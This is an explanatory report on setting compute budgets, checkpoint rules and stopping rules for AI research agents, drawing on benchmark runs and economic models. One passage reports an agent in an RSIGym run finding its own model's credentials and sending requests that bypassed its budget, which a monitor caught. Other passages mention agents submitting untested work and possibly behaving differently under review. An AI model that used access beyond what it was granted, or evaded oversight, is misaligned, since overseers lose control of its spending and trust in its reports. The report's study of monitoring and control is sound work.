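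| Cap of $1,835, and the agent may stop earlier | $1,900 |
| Principal knows θ and sets each budget | $2,040 |

The agent's freedom to stop early is worth about $150 per project here, proportionally much more than in the earlier example with lasting returns. Many of these projects are so unlikely to succeed that an informed agent gives up on them early.

### Which errors in the inputs matter

The principal will usually have only rough estimates of θ, λ and V. The table shows the budget she would choose if one estimate were wrong, and what she would gain from that budget if the true values were those of the example. With correct estimates, she would gain $1,754.

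| Mistaken estimate | Budget | Actual expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| θ is 10% | $747 | $1,402 |
| θ is 40% | $2,539 | $1,469 |
| V is $10,000 | $811 | $1,462 |
| V is $40,000 | $2,277 | $1,588 |
| One solution per $500 | $1,139 | $1,672 |
| One solution per $2,000 | $1,622 | $1,752 |
| One solution per $4,000 | $0 | $0 |

If her estimate of θ or V is double or half the true value, she loses between 9% and 20% of the gain. An error in λ has two opposing effects. If she thinks solutions take more compute than they do, she expects the agent to need longer to find one, but she also expects each dollar to buy less. These effects nearly cancel when she thinks a solution takes $2,000 instead of $1,000. At $4,000, the second effect is larger and she never starts. The most expensive mistake in the table is therefore rejecting a good type of project because the agent seems too slow.

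### Estimating λ and θ from past runs

A record of similar projects can give both θ and λ, provided it includes the failures. With a constant λ, the share of projects solved after spending x is θ(1 − e^(−λx)). This curve levels off at θ, and how quickly it does so gives λ.

Suppose an operator has run 200 projects with a limit of $2,000 each. The agent solved 25 of them within the first $1,000 and 9 more within the second $1,000. Successes fell by a factor of 25/9 over $1,000, so λ is ln(25/9) per $1,000, or one solution per $979. At that rate, the agent solves 87% of the solvable problems within $2,000. Since 17% of the projects succeeded, θ is about 19.5%. The formula then gives a budget of about $1,520.

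If there had been 13 late successes instead of nine, the estimates would be one solution per $1,530 and a θ of 26%, and the budget would rise to about $2,210. The estimates depend most on the late successes, and there are few of them. With a limit of $300, the operator would expect five or six successes in the first half of the budget and about five in the second, and chance could easily make the second number larger. She can estimate the product θλ from short runs, which is enough to decide whether a project is worth starting, but not when to stop.

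The runs in *h1* (2026), which tests a theorem-proving system on six Erdős problems, are closer to what she needs. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 16 attempts at each problem, and the analysis varies both the number of attempts and the time at which an attempt would have ended. However, the costs cover only successful attempts, and one problem has no cost because all 16 attempts ended in software errors.

The cost of successful attempts can be a very misleading guide to how much to budget. According to the announcement thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI put the tokens needed to solve ten open mathematical problems with Astra at roughly $2,000 in total. That is about $200 per problem, but a principal can't set a budget from it without knowing how much OpenAI spent on problems that Astra failed to solve.

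### What a solution cost in the Erdős runs

Epoch AI did report its failures, so its test on 68 open conjectures shows how much less the successful attempts can cost than all attempts combined. Astra's 14 successful attempts, on five conjectures, cost about $4,600 in total, or $330 per attempt. All attempts combined cost over $220,000, so about 98% of the money went to attempts that failed.

Astra's prices were not yet public, so Epoch AI metered its spending at an older model's prices, which were about half of Astra's eventual prices. Most attempts in the first round therefore cost between $545 and $572 instead of $300. Epoch AI later corrected the score by counting only solutions that had cost at most $300, which excluded a disproof of a third conjecture found in the same round for $405. The published total of roughly $20,000 for the round corresponds to the intended limit, but the actual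 costs per attempt imply a total of about $37,000.

The $220,000 total covers all attempts by Astra, including the first round. It may also include attempts that infrastructure faults cut short, which Epoch AI excludes from its count.

| What is counted | Spending | Conjectures solved | Cost per conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, cut off at $300 | $20,000 | 2 | $10,000 |
| First round, as actually run | $37,000 | 3 | $12,000 |
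| All attempts | $220,000 | 5 | $44,000 |
| Attempts after the first round | $183,000 | 2 | $92,000 |

The last row includes repeated solutions of conjectures that Astra had already settled, but these cost only about $2,700. A principal who valued each solution at $20,000 should have paid for only the first round. The later attempts would have been worth paying for only if she valued a solution at more than about $90,000. Epoch AI didn't design those attempts as an experiment, so a better-planned second round might have cost less.

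These results also show that two very different pairs of θ and λ can fit the same short runs. If Astra could solve all 17 conjectures that Epoch AI listed as solved by late October (θ = 25% of the set), its three solutions in the first round would imply a rate λ of one solution per $2,870. If it could solve only the five it eventually solved (θ = 7%), λ would be one per $610. With V at $20,000, the first pair gives a budget of about $1,970 per conjecture and the second about $565.

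The later attempts help to choose between the two pairs. They cost about $2,800 for each conjecture still open after the first round. If the first pair were right, that would have been enough to solve about nine more, but Astra solved two. The second pair was bound to fit better because it uses the final count, but the small number of new solutions is still strong evidence against the first. The $545 to $572 that Epoch AI spent on failed attempts happened to be close to the second pair's budget. A limit of $300 would have been right for a principal who valued a solution at about $13,000.

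The 7% estimate applies only to this version of Astra. OpenAI's October release came from a different model and solved many of the conjectures, so a principal who kept using 7% for newer models would set their compute budgets too low.

### The cost of writing a proof down

Repeated attempts at a single conjecture suggest that the success rate per dollar is not constant during an attempt. Astra proved problem 126 in all four of its attempts, for $154, $194, $247 and $249. If the rate had been constant at one proof per $211, the average of these costs, there would be only about a 5% chance that all four proofs would cost at least $154. It seems more likely that every proof requires a minimum amount of work.

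Part of that work is formalisation, which means writing the argument in the language Lean so that a computer can check it. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a formalisation system whose three runs on Erdős problems cost $189, $257 and $624 at GPT-5.5 list prices. Epoch AI gives a more extreme case, OpenAI's solution of the Erdős unit distance problem. The solution took 18 pages, but its formalisation took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on.

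If writing down a proof costs $200 once the agent has found the idea, a $300 cap leaves only $100 for finding it. In the example, the principal should subtract the $200 from the prize, which reduces the search budget by only about $10, and then add $200 to that budget for formalisation, for a total of about $1,750. But she should release this $200 only if the agent has the idea, and as with any private progress, the agent may claim to have it when it doesn't.

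When a task requires a minimum amount of work, failure before that point is no evidence that it can't be done. If no agent could have finished a proof for less than $150, the belief that the conjecture is solvable should start to fall only after the agent has spent $150.

### What longer runs bring

For many other tasks, the success rate falls during a run. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a set of AI research tasks based on published work, agents made most of their progress early and typically stopped improving after about nine hours. They spent much of the later compute on retries, debugging and similar experiments.

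The stopping condition still works when the rate λ falls, provided the principal uses its current value. In the example, her belief is 8.4% after $1,000 without success, and the next dollar still returns $1.68 on average. If the rate halves at that point because the agent is stuck, the return drops to 84 cents and she should end the run. If a fresh copy of the agent restored the original rate, it would be worth spending up to another $560, with an expected gain of about $170.

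Two studies find that starting over eventually works better than continuing a session. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares long sessions with repeated independent ones across four benchmarks and four agent systems. It measures quality with Elo ratings, which are based on pairwise comparisons. Starting over and keeping the best result gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. Several agents at first improved faster than this within a session, but at the largest budgets all were improving more slowly in the combined results. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) finds the same pattern and describes agents that repeatedly declared their GPU program optimal and then waited, despite prompts to continue. Restarting them didn't help, because they resumed the conversation in which they had decided to stop.

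However, *Infrathon* (2026), which tests agents on speeding up AI software, found that one long run beat the best of two or four shorter ones in nine of 12 comparisons with equal processor time. The long run was better on all six tasks for GPT-6 Astra and on three for Claude Opus 5.5. When a new session becomes worthwhile therefore depends on the model and the task, so the principal has to measure it for the agent she uses. The choice of model can also depend on the budget, since Astra was ahead of Opus 5.5 after a quarter of the time but behind from the halfway point on.

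More elaborate systems can solve more problems at a much higher price. ProofCouncil, a system that coordinates many model calls, solved six of nine analysed problems in the FirstProof mathematics challenge at about $350 per problem attempted, according to *ProofCouncil* (2026). A single query to GPT-5.5 Pro solved four, at about $12 per problem attempted. The single query therefore cost $27 per solution, while ProofCouncil's two additional solutions cost about $1,500 each. Although the comparison involves two different systems, it again shows that an additional solution can cost much more than an average one.

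A different formula applies to tasks that produce a score instead of a single success. If every tenfold increase in compute improves the result by an amount worth W dollars, the principal should stop after spending W/2.3, or about $430 when W is $1,000. This budget is proportional to W, so an agent that values improvement three times as much as the principal wants three times the budget. In the one-prize example, tripling V raised the budget by only 73%. An agent with a strong bias toward continuing may therefore waste more on a task with gradual improvement than on a search for a single solution.

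### Limits in current research environments

The environments in which researchers test agents normally set one limit for all tasks.

| Environment | Limit per run | What happened with more compute |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős | $300 and 72 hours | Two more conjectures for about $183,000 |
| RSIGym | $500 for training and testing models | Mixed results with $1,000 |
| TasteVal | 40 hours on an H100 and 120 hours elapsed | 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's runs improved after hour 30 |
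| *MLE-bench* | Usually 24 hours on one processor | One system gained four percentile points by hour 72 |

A uniform limit makes sense for comparing models, which is what these environments are for. The formula implies that an operator who wants results should set different budgets for different projects. With λ and V from the example, a project with a 10% chance should get about $750 and one with a 40% chance about $2,540. None of the four environments puts a dollar value on a success, so we can't use the formula to judge whether their limits are too high or too low.

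In RSIGym, the limit had little influence on when agents stopped. Meng and colleagues report that every run ended voluntarily and that none used up its budget, even when they doubled it to $1,000. The GPT agents each spent between nine and 12 hours on five tasks, compared with 24 to 37 hours for the Claude agents, and GPT-6 Sol submitted its work on two tasks without completing any tests of it. Working longer didn't always improve the score. In one repeated run with the larger budget, Claude Opus 5 spent $869 instead of $440 and scored six percentage points lower.

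TasteVal shows a problem with defining c. Jaffe and Sherburn limit processor time, which they price at $2.50 an hour, so 40 hours cost $100. But an average run with Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282, because the total also includes the agents' own thinking and coding. The full cost is therefore about $7 per processor hour. A principal who set c to $2.50 would set the budget too high by roughly the amount of compute a solution normally takes.

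The price of the same work can also change while the agent's ability stays the same. In preliminary experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn cut the cost of the agent that designs the experiments to about a fifth of what it had been by reusing stored text more efficiently, and measured performance did not change. When they made Claude Opus 5 think more between experiments, the total cost rose by 53%. The model's efficiency with processor time rose by an estimated 38%, though the margin of error includes a loss of efficiency. The principal should therefore recalculate λ per dollar whenever the software around the model changes.

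A compute cap also has to cover all the compute an agent can reach. In one RSIGym run, Claude Opus 5 found the credentials for its own model and used them to send requests to about 14 models. It checked its balance before and after and confirmed that these requests didn't count against its budget. A monitoring agent reported this, and the researchers stopped the run after 15 successful requests costing about six cents. Otherwise, the agent could have kept working after its official budget ran out.

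### Problems of unknown difficulty

So far, a good project has had a known λ, but problems that look alike can differ greatly in difficulty. *LEVER* (2026) uses records from a system that solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems. Excluding the 150 most expensive problems, the median time was 0.3 hours. One problem took 5.5 days, about 440 times as long. An operator who set a limit based on typical cases would have given up on that problem, even though the system could solve it.

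When the principal doesn't know λ, early failure reduces the chance that a problem is easy faster than the chance that it is hard. Suppose that in the example, 10% of projects are easy, with one solution per $500, and another 10% are hard, with one per $5,000. The best budget is about $980. The chance that the project is solvable is still 11% at that point, more than twice the earlier cutoff of 5%. The principal should stop anyway, because 85% of that chance comes from hard problems, on which further spending is too unlikely to produce a solution to be worthwhile. She can't use one cutoff belief for every project and also has to keep track of difficulty.

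*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) adds a choice between approaches. An agent seeks a single breakthrough and can spend resources to develop new approaches, each of which may be valid or flawed. A valid approach succeeds quickly if the problem is easy and slowly if it is hard. When an approach fails, the agent can't tell whether the approach is flawed or the problem is hard.

For example, suppose half of all approaches are valid and half of all problems are easy. A valid approach produces an average of one solution per $100 on an easy problem and one per $1,000 on a hard one. After the agent spends $200 on a first approach without success, the chance that it is valid falls from 50% to 32%. If the agent then spends $200 on a second approach and fails again, the chance that the first is valid rises to 36%. The second failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard, so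 the first failure is weaker evidence against the first approach.

Wu finds that the best strategy alternates between new approaches and ones the agent had abandoned, whereas an agent that knows the difficulty never returns to an abandoned approach. Over time, the agent should also put more work into its existing approaches before it looks for another. A principal who gives each approach a fixed budget and forbids the agent to return to it would prevent this strategy. She would do better to set one budget for the whole problem and let the agent divide it.

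The agent may not divide the compute budget as the principal would like. In the second part of Wu's paper, an investor pays for the search and gives an entrepreneur a share of the prize. Both want to solve the problem as soon as possible, but the entrepreneur spends too long on each approach and tries too few. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations also stayed with one direction for too long, although they had no share of a prize.

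### Budgets without a usable prior

An operator with a new model may know roughly how long solutions take but have no idea what share of problems it can solve. She can still choose the budget that limits her largest possible regret, the difference between what she gains and what she could have gained if she had known θ.

The two extreme cases determine this budget. If the problem is unsolvable, her regret is the whole budget. If it is certainly solvable, her regret is the chance that the run ends too soon, multiplied by the $19,000 that a solution is worth on average after the cost of finding it. These are equal when

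B = 19,000 × e^(−B/1,000)

which gives a budget of about $2,170. It is the same budget that she would set if she believed θ to be 32%. If θ is actually 20%, she gains about $120 less than with the best budget for that value. Choosing the budget at random wouldn't reduce her largest regret, because a short run loses more solutions than a long run of the same average length gains.

This calculation ignores anything the agent knows. The rule from He and colleagues for a principal without a prior does use the agent's knowledge, and there random limits help because they make it less attractive for an agent with a poor project to ask for more. They also show that the rule still gives the best guarantee if the principal knows only an upper bound on the agent's bias, as long as she designs the rule for that bound. This would suit an operator who is sure that the agent wants to continue for too long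 but doesn't know by how much. It wouldn't help if the agent might be biased toward stopping.

*Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026), by three of the same economists, studies a principal who maximises her lowest expected payoff across all possible distributions of circumstances. The agent's bias can vary with the circumstances. If the bias is small when low actions are appropriate, the best rule gives the agent exactly the action it wants in those circumstances. At higher levels, each request leads to its own random draw of the action, and above a certain point, all requests lead to the same draw. In budget terms, the principal would approve small requests as they are and randomise the amount granted for larger ones.

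McGovern and colleagues also consider several decisions at once. When the principal doesn't know how circumstances are distributed for each decision or how they are related, linking the decisions gains her nothing in the worst case, provided that the preferences have a similar structure in each. A shared budget for several projects links decisions. Earlier, such a budget limited the harm from an agent with an unknown bias, but the principal knew the two projects' chances, though not which project had which, and could work out a sensible total. Without that knowledge, the projects might all be promising or all hopeless, so a fixed total could be far too small or far too large.

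## Checkpoint rules for extending or ending a run

A compute budget set before a run doesn't account for results that arrive during it. Research agents report promising scores, failed tests and partial results as they work, and the principal has to decide how much more compute each report justifies. With the sliding deadline, she can make most of these decisions before the run starts.

### From a sliding deadline to a procedure

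The principal first defines a success so that a program or an outside reviewer can check it, such as an improvement of at least two percentage points on data the agent has never used. She then estimates how often each kind of result she expects occurs on good projects and how often it occurs on bad ones. The first estimate divided by the second is the result's likelihood ratio, L, which measures its strength as evidence.

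During the run, a program keeps a running total of the log-odds that the project is good. The total starts at the log-odds of the cutoff type, falls at the rate λ₁ − λ₀ while the agent works without a success, and changes by ln L with each result. The run ends when the total reaches the agent's cutoff, so at any point

compute left = (current log-odds − cutoff log-odds) / (λ₁ − λ₀)

A result that is equally likely on good and bad projects has an L of 1 and adds no time. An agent's list of next steps is usually this kind of result. Under this procedure, the lists that came before the 24-hour extension in Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations would have added no time, and the weak rejects from the agents' own reviews might have shortened the runs.

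### One run through four checkpoints

This run uses the earlier example with false successes. A good project has a success every ten days on average and a bad one every 50 days, so each success has an L of 5 and adds 20.1 days. The total starts at 46% and the run ends at 7.4%. The principal also has another system replicate each success. Suppose a replication passes 80% of the time if the project is good and 10% of the time if it is bad. A pass then has an L of 8 and adds 26.0 days, while a failure has an L of 2/9 and subtracts 18.8 days. Replications have their own allowance, so they don't use up the agent's days.

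| Checkpoint | Result | Change in log-odds | Log-odds | Chance that the project is good | Compute left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | −0.16 | 46% | 29.5 days |
| Day 10 | No success | −0.80 | −0.96 | 28% | 19.5 days |
| Day 20 | One success, not yet replicated | −0.80 + 1.61 | −0.15 | 46% | 29.6 days |
| Day 22 | The replication fails | −0.16 − 1.50 | −1.82 | 14% | 8.8 days |
| Day 30 | A second success, which replicates | −0.64 + 1.61 + 2.08 | +1.23 | 77% | 46.9 days |

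Without the replication, the first success would have kept the run going until day 49.6. The failed replication brings the deadline back to day 30.8, so the first success adds only 1.3 days. The confirmed success adds 46.1 days. Because the replication changes the deadline so much, the principal may want to hold back the extension for a new success until the replication is finished, if the agent has enough compute left to keep working in the meantime.

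The second success comes less than a day before the deadline. If it had come on day 31, the run would already have ended, and ending it would still have been the right decision on the evidence available. A run can also lose an experiment that is almost complete, because platforms such as the one built by Meng and colleagues stop training runs in progress when the balance reaches zero. The agent should therefore start an experiment only if its remaining balance covers the whole cost.

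The 7.4% cutoff is slightly too strict here because it is calculated as if successes were never followed by replications, which make them more informative. With perfect replications, a success would be conclusive and the cutoff would fall to 4.3%, so the right value lies between 4.3% and 7.4%.

### Why repeated looks mislead

The log-odds total needs a starting probability. A principal who doesn't have one may prefer an ordinary significance test, which accepts a result if luck alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. That 5% limit holds only if the amount of data doesn't depend on the results.

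Suppose an agent compares a new training method with the old one in pairs of training runs, and a useless method would win half of the pairs on average. If the agent runs exactly 20 pairs, a test at the 5% level requires 15 wins, which a useless method achieves 2.1% of the time. If the agent instead applies the test after every pair and stops as soon as it passes, the chance that a useless method passes within 20 pairs rises to 9.9%, almost twice what the test is meant to allow. With no limit on the number of pairs, a useless method is certain to pass eventually. An agent can cause this unintentionally by stopping when the results look good and continuing when they don't.

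An e-process is a measure of evidence that avoids the problem. It is the running version of the e-values that came up earlier as a way of dividing a budget among agents. In symbols, it is a sequence of numbers E₁, E₂, and so on, none of them negative, such that

average of E at time τ ≤ 1 whenever the project is worthless

for every rule τ that decides when to stop using only the data so far. Ville's inequality then limits the false positives:

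probability that E ever reaches 1/α ≤ α

An e-process is the money held by a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the project is worthless. If the claim is true, her bets are fair, and she has at most a 5% chance of ever holding $20, no matter how she decides when to stop.

In the example, the principal can start a running total at 1, multiply it by 1.4 after each win and multiply it by 0.6 after each loss. A useless method multiplies the total by 1 on average, so this is an e-process, and reaching 20 corresponds to the 5% standard. After 20 pairs with 16 wins, the total is 28 and the method passes. With 15 wins, the total is 12 and the method does not pass, although it would pass the ordinary test. A method with a true win rate of 70% needs about 36 pairs, on average, to reach 20. This stricter standard lets the agent check the total after every pair and stop at any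 time.

The evidence in the checkpoint procedure is also an e-process, as long as the likelihood ratios are correct. In the worked run, it is 4.0 on day 30. This justifies up to 46.9 more days of compute but is far below the 20 that would justify announcing a discovery. The principal therefore needs separate standards for continuing a project and for believing its result. Neither standard protects her if the agent produces false successes more often than she has assumed.

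E-processes can also limit the opposite mistake, ending a run that would have succeeded. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) tests the hypothesis that a run will succeed. Another model scores each of the agent's actions, and a program calculates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one. If the program ends a run when this ratio reaches 1/α, it wrongly ends at most a share α of the runs that would have succeeded.

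Guo's deadline is a simple case of such a test. After 29.3 days, having no conclusive success is 18.7 times as likely on a bad project as on a good one, and the deadline ends 5.3% of good projects.

In practice, nobody knows the exact probabilities of the scores, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio from past runs and set the threshold using other past runs that succeeded. To be 95% confident of wrongly ending no more than 5% of successful runs, they need at least 59 successes for the threshold alone. An operator can collect that many for short tasks, but doing so would be difficult for research projects that each take a week.

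### Contracts built on e-processes

*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) applies the earlier idea of an entry cost to an agent that chooses when to stop. If the principal pays once, at the end, the reward divided by the entry cost C must be an e-process to guarantee that an agent with a worthless project can't profit on average, whatever stopping rule it uses. This condition is also sufficient.

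She can also pay at milestones. If she promises r₁ when the evidence first reaches a₁, r₂ when it reaches a₂, and so on, Ville's inequality limits what a worthless project can expect to collect, and the contract is safe if

r₁/a₁ + r₂/a₂ + … ≤ C

With an entry cost of $1,000, she could pay $1,500 when the evidence reaches 5, another $8,000 at 20 and another $30,000 at 100. If the project is worthless, these three payments cost her at most $300, $400 and $300 on average.

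An AI agent can't pay an entry cost, but the same arithmetic applies to compute. If the principal grants 20 extra days when the evidence reaches 5 and another 60 when it reaches 20, a bad project gets at most 20/5 + 60/20 = 7 extra days on average. She can calculate this limit without knowing the agent's bias or stopping rule.

Contracts matter more directly when a company buys research from an AI provider, because the provider can save money by secretly using a cheaper model. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that common payment rules fail if the customer can leave at any time. For example, a customer who wants one proof will leave after the first success. If she pays per success, the provider receives one payment whichever model it uses, so it prefers the model with the lower cost per success. In the paper's data, Claude Opus 4.1 costs about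 3.4 times as much per task as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but succeeds only 1.2 times as often.

The cheapest contract that works for any stopping rule pays in proportion to the likelihood ratio between the better and the cheaper model. If a principal uses the checkpoint procedure, an unnoticed switch to a cheaper model would also lower λ₁ and cause her to end good projects too soon.

### When to hold reviews

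Software can end a run exactly when its budget runs out, so the principal needs reviews only for results that might change the budget. If only a review can end a run, widely spaced reviews reduce her gain. In the earlier example, where successes are conclusive and the agent uses all the time it gets, the best day to stop is day 24.0, which gives the principal a gain of 35.8%. If she reviews the project every 20 days, she does better to stop on day 20, for a gain of 35.4%, than to wait until day 40, for a gain of 32.9%.

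Reviews can also catch problems that the log-odds total misses, such as an agent repeating the same failed experiment. If a run goes wrong in this way ν times a day on average, a day of compute costs c and a review costs k, the cheapest interval between reviews is roughly

√(2k / νc)

because a longer interval saves on reviews but wastes, on average, half an interval of compute each time something goes wrong. If reviews cost $90, compute costs $100 a day and a run goes wrong every 20 days, the principal should hold a review about every six days. Reviews that cost four times as much should be twice as far apart.

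*ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) measured how much compute agents waste when they don't act on early results. The agents worked with simulated processors that replay recorded training runs, so each task had a known answer. In one task, agents used a rule about speed and accuracy to decide which of nine training algorithms to adopt. Eight of the nine fail the rule within the first half hour of training. A schedule that stopped them at that point took 4.0 hours, but Claude Opus 5.5 trained every candidate to the end and took 19.0 hours to reach the same answer. Over 12 runs by several models, 68% of the processor time went to candidates whose own results had already ruled them out.

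In another task, the agents could use up to 49 training runs to find the best of three algorithms. The reference schedule tested the results at three points fixed in advance and stopped at the second, after 24 training runs. Pakhomov and colleagues then had agents write a plan before starting. Of 48 plans, 27 included interim tests, and those experiments took between 0.64 and 1.30 times as long as the reference. In 17 other experiments, the agents did all 49 training runs and took about twice as long as the reference. Some of those agents had planned a single final analysis, which is statistically valid but rules out finishing early.

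Whether the agent should know when reviews will happen depends on the purpose of the reviews. *Midterm Review* (Cetemen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies a worker whose effort is hidden and whose pay is capped. A review lets the employer use the rest of the job as a reward or punishment. The best policy has at most four outcomes: dismissal, continuation under a hard standard, continuation under an easier one, or immediate full pay with no more work. A very early review does harm because it reveals almost nothing, while a late one leaves little future work to offer as a reward. Choosing the date at random can ease this tradeoff.

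In Cetemen and colleagues' main model, reviews work only because the worker cares about the future. If an AI agent doesn't, reviews can only give the principal information. Cetemen and colleagues cite Varas and colleagues (2020), who find that regular reviews can be best when information matters most, and random inspections can be best when the main purpose is to motivate the agent.

People can learn to evade predictable inspections. In a field experiment reported in *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018), sellers of hake were about 3.5 times as likely to hide their fish when inspections were both frequent and predictable as under any other schedule, because they had learned when the inspectors would come. An AI agent that can recognise a review may also behave differently during it, so surprise checks make sense for anything it can hide, such as unreported tests. *Embedded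 Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests combining regular and event-triggered reviews for whole AI companies. A principal could do the same for a single run by adding a check whenever the agent claims a success.

As with checks on the agent's beliefs, the principal should order a closer look only when the result is likely to change the budget. In the worked run, the replication on day 22 was worth ordering because it would make the deadline 14.3 days earlier on average for a bad project and 17.0 days later for a good one. A review on day 10 could not have moved the deadline in either direction because there was no success to examine.

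Saig and colleagues find that when a cheap evaluation and an expensive one are independent, the best contract for obtaining the highest-quality work needs to pay for only one combination of results. They also give an example in which good work costs 1 and is worth 2, but verifying it costs another 1, so the customer gains nothing.

### Standards that change during a run

So far, each result has counted the same whenever it arrives. Two economic models give reasons to change the rules as a project goes on. *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (McClellan, 2022) considers a regulator who decides whether to approve a drug while the company pays for the trials and can quit at any time. The regulator makes no payments. If she also controlled the trials, she would approve at one fixed level of evidence. But when the company is about to quit, she may gain by lowering the standard just enough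 for it to continue.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose the regulator gains 1 from approving a good drug and loses 4 from approving a bad one, and the drug has a 50% chance of being good. She approves it if that probability rises to 90%, and the company quits if it falls to 30%. Ignoring costs and delays, the probability reaches 90% first one time in three, and her expected gain is 0.167. If she instead lowers the standard to 85% when the probability falls to 30%, and this persuades the company to continue until 20%, her expected gain rises to 0.192. However, 15% of the drugs approved under the lower standard are bad, compared with 10% of those approved at 90%.

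In McClellan's solution, the approval standard falls only when the evidence reaches a new low at which the company would otherwise quit. The standard never rises again, and if the evidence falls below a certain point, the regulator rejects the drug. If the company has private information about the drug at the start, the regulator may offer a fast track to a company that claims to be optimistic. The fast track begins with a low standard, which jumps up if the early results are poor. A pessimistic company expects poor results, so it has less reason to pretend to be optimistic.

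The argument for accepting weaker evidence from long runs applies to a principal who evaluates results from an outside lab that pays for its own compute. A principal who runs the agent herself can restart it when it stops, so she has less reason to accept weaker evidence. If she does lower her standard for long runs, she should expect more false results from them.

*Designing Deadlines* (Madsen, 2022) studies a firm whose expert adviser wants a project to last longer because he keeps his job until it ends. When the firm can learn from the project's output, the deadline is hard at first and softens as performance declines, meaning that later output affects it more. In the worked run, by contrast, a success adds 20.1 days to the sliding deadline at any stage. Madsen's contract also includes incentive payments that shrink as the deadline approaches, so a softening deadline may not work for a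 principal who can't pay her agent.

Feng, Westerfield and colleagues also find a role for soft deadlines combined with random cancellation. If the sponsor can't commit to the cancellation probabilities, she spends more time and resources on a project that is worth less to her.

### Stopping rules now in use

Most systems for AI research use simpler rules. The agent in Jain and Linares (2026), *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, tunes programs that steer spacecraft. Its search ends when it reaches the target, runs out of time, money or allotted runs, or makes three failed or invalid proposals in a row. The search also ends when none of the last six runs has beaten the earlier best score by more than the normal variation between runs. The agent must complete at least six experiments, covering at least four parts of the search, before it may choose to stop short of the target. Before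 each experiment, it must write down a numerical result that would count as a failure.

How strongly six disappointing runs count against a project depends on how often a good project produces a success. If each experiment on a good project has a 20% chance of a conclusive success, six failures lower the belief that the project is good from 46% to 18%, and it takes about 13 to reach the 4.3% cutoff. If the chance is 5%, six failures lower it only to 38%, and it takes about 57 to reach the cutoff. A fixed limit of six would therefore end many good projects whose experiments rarely succeed. A single lucky high score can also delay the stop, because it restarts the count. Jain and Linares repeat the best configurations with new random seeds before they accept a result, but only after the search has ended.

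Successive halving is a common rule for choosing among many runs. The principal might start 16 runs for an hour each, then continue the best eight to two hours, the best four to four hours, the best two to eight hours and the best one to 16. This takes 48 hours of compute instead of the 256 needed to finish every run. But if the run that would eventually win has a 90% chance of surviving each cut, it survives all four only 66% of the time. The rule also ranks runs against each other and has no cutoff belief, so it gives one run the full 16 hours even when all of them are hopeless and ends half at the first cut even when all are promising.

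Other systems forecast the outcome of a single run. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) fits a curve to a model's training error every 30 seconds and ends training if the predicted final result is clearly worse than the best so far. *BAGEN* (2026) ends an agent's run when the model itself predicts that it can't succeed within its budget, and *Doomed from the Start* (2026) uses a series of automatic checks set to keep 90% of the runs that would succeed. In *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026), the search stops when its best result falls short of the required evidence, which rises with the number of trials. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) compares an elaborate rule with fixed round limits.

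| Rule | Saving | Cost in results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 predicts failure (*BAGEN*) | 64% of tokens on failed runs | 6.6% false stops |
| Claude Opus predicts failure (*BAGEN*) | 28% of tokens on failed runs | 2.2% false stops |
| Series of checks (*Doomed from the Start*) | Up to 60% of tokens | About 10% of successes |
| Evidence ratio (Sadhuka and colleagues) | 20% of tokens on one dataset | At least 10% of accuracy |
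| Rising standard of evidence (*Can a search hold its own bar?*) | About 92% of trials | No clear difference |
| One round instead of six (*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*) | 86% of tokens | No measurable loss |
| Elaborate stopping rule (*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*) | None, as it used 129% more tokens | No clear difference |

The elaborate rule stopped after 2.4 rounds on average but used more than twice as many tokens as six full rounds, presumably because deciding when to stop took so many. The large saving from the rising standard came from a search in which no result met it, so there was little to lose by stopping early. That search doesn't show how often the rule would miss a real discovery.

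The acceptable rate of false stops depends on how much a success is worth. In the earlier example of a $20,000 prize and a $1,560 budget, failed runs account for about $1,310 of the expected spending per project. A rule that saves 64% of that is worthwhile if it ends fewer than about 27% of the runs that would have succeeded. For a rule that saves 28%, the limit is about 12%. All the forecasting rules in the table would probably be worthwhile if their results carried over to research. But those results come mainly from short tasks, and agents' confidence halfway through long searches poorly predicted the outcome.

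A stopping rule also needs something to enforce it. *SelfAI* (2025) lets an agent end its own search when improvements become small. But *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) finds that agents using search tools rarely stopped unless software made them, even after judging five results in a row useless.

Pakhomov and colleagues divide the work between the agent and a program. For each candidate, the agent first names the result that could rule it out using the fewest resources. The program runs the experiments and wakes the agent when one of these results arrives. If the agent rejects the candidate, the program cancels that candidate's remaining experiments. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejected a candidate seven seconds after seeing its score, which cancelled an evaluation that would have taken 8.1 hours. The whole task took 4.5 hours, compared with 9.7 hours in a run without the program.

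Across five models, this system removed 82% of the excess time over the reference schedules. Simply telling agents to keep every processor busy had increased the share of unnecessary work from 21% to 26%. The 82% may overstate the benefit for other projects, because Pakhomov and colleagues chose tasks on which agents wasted time and tuned the system on those same tasks.
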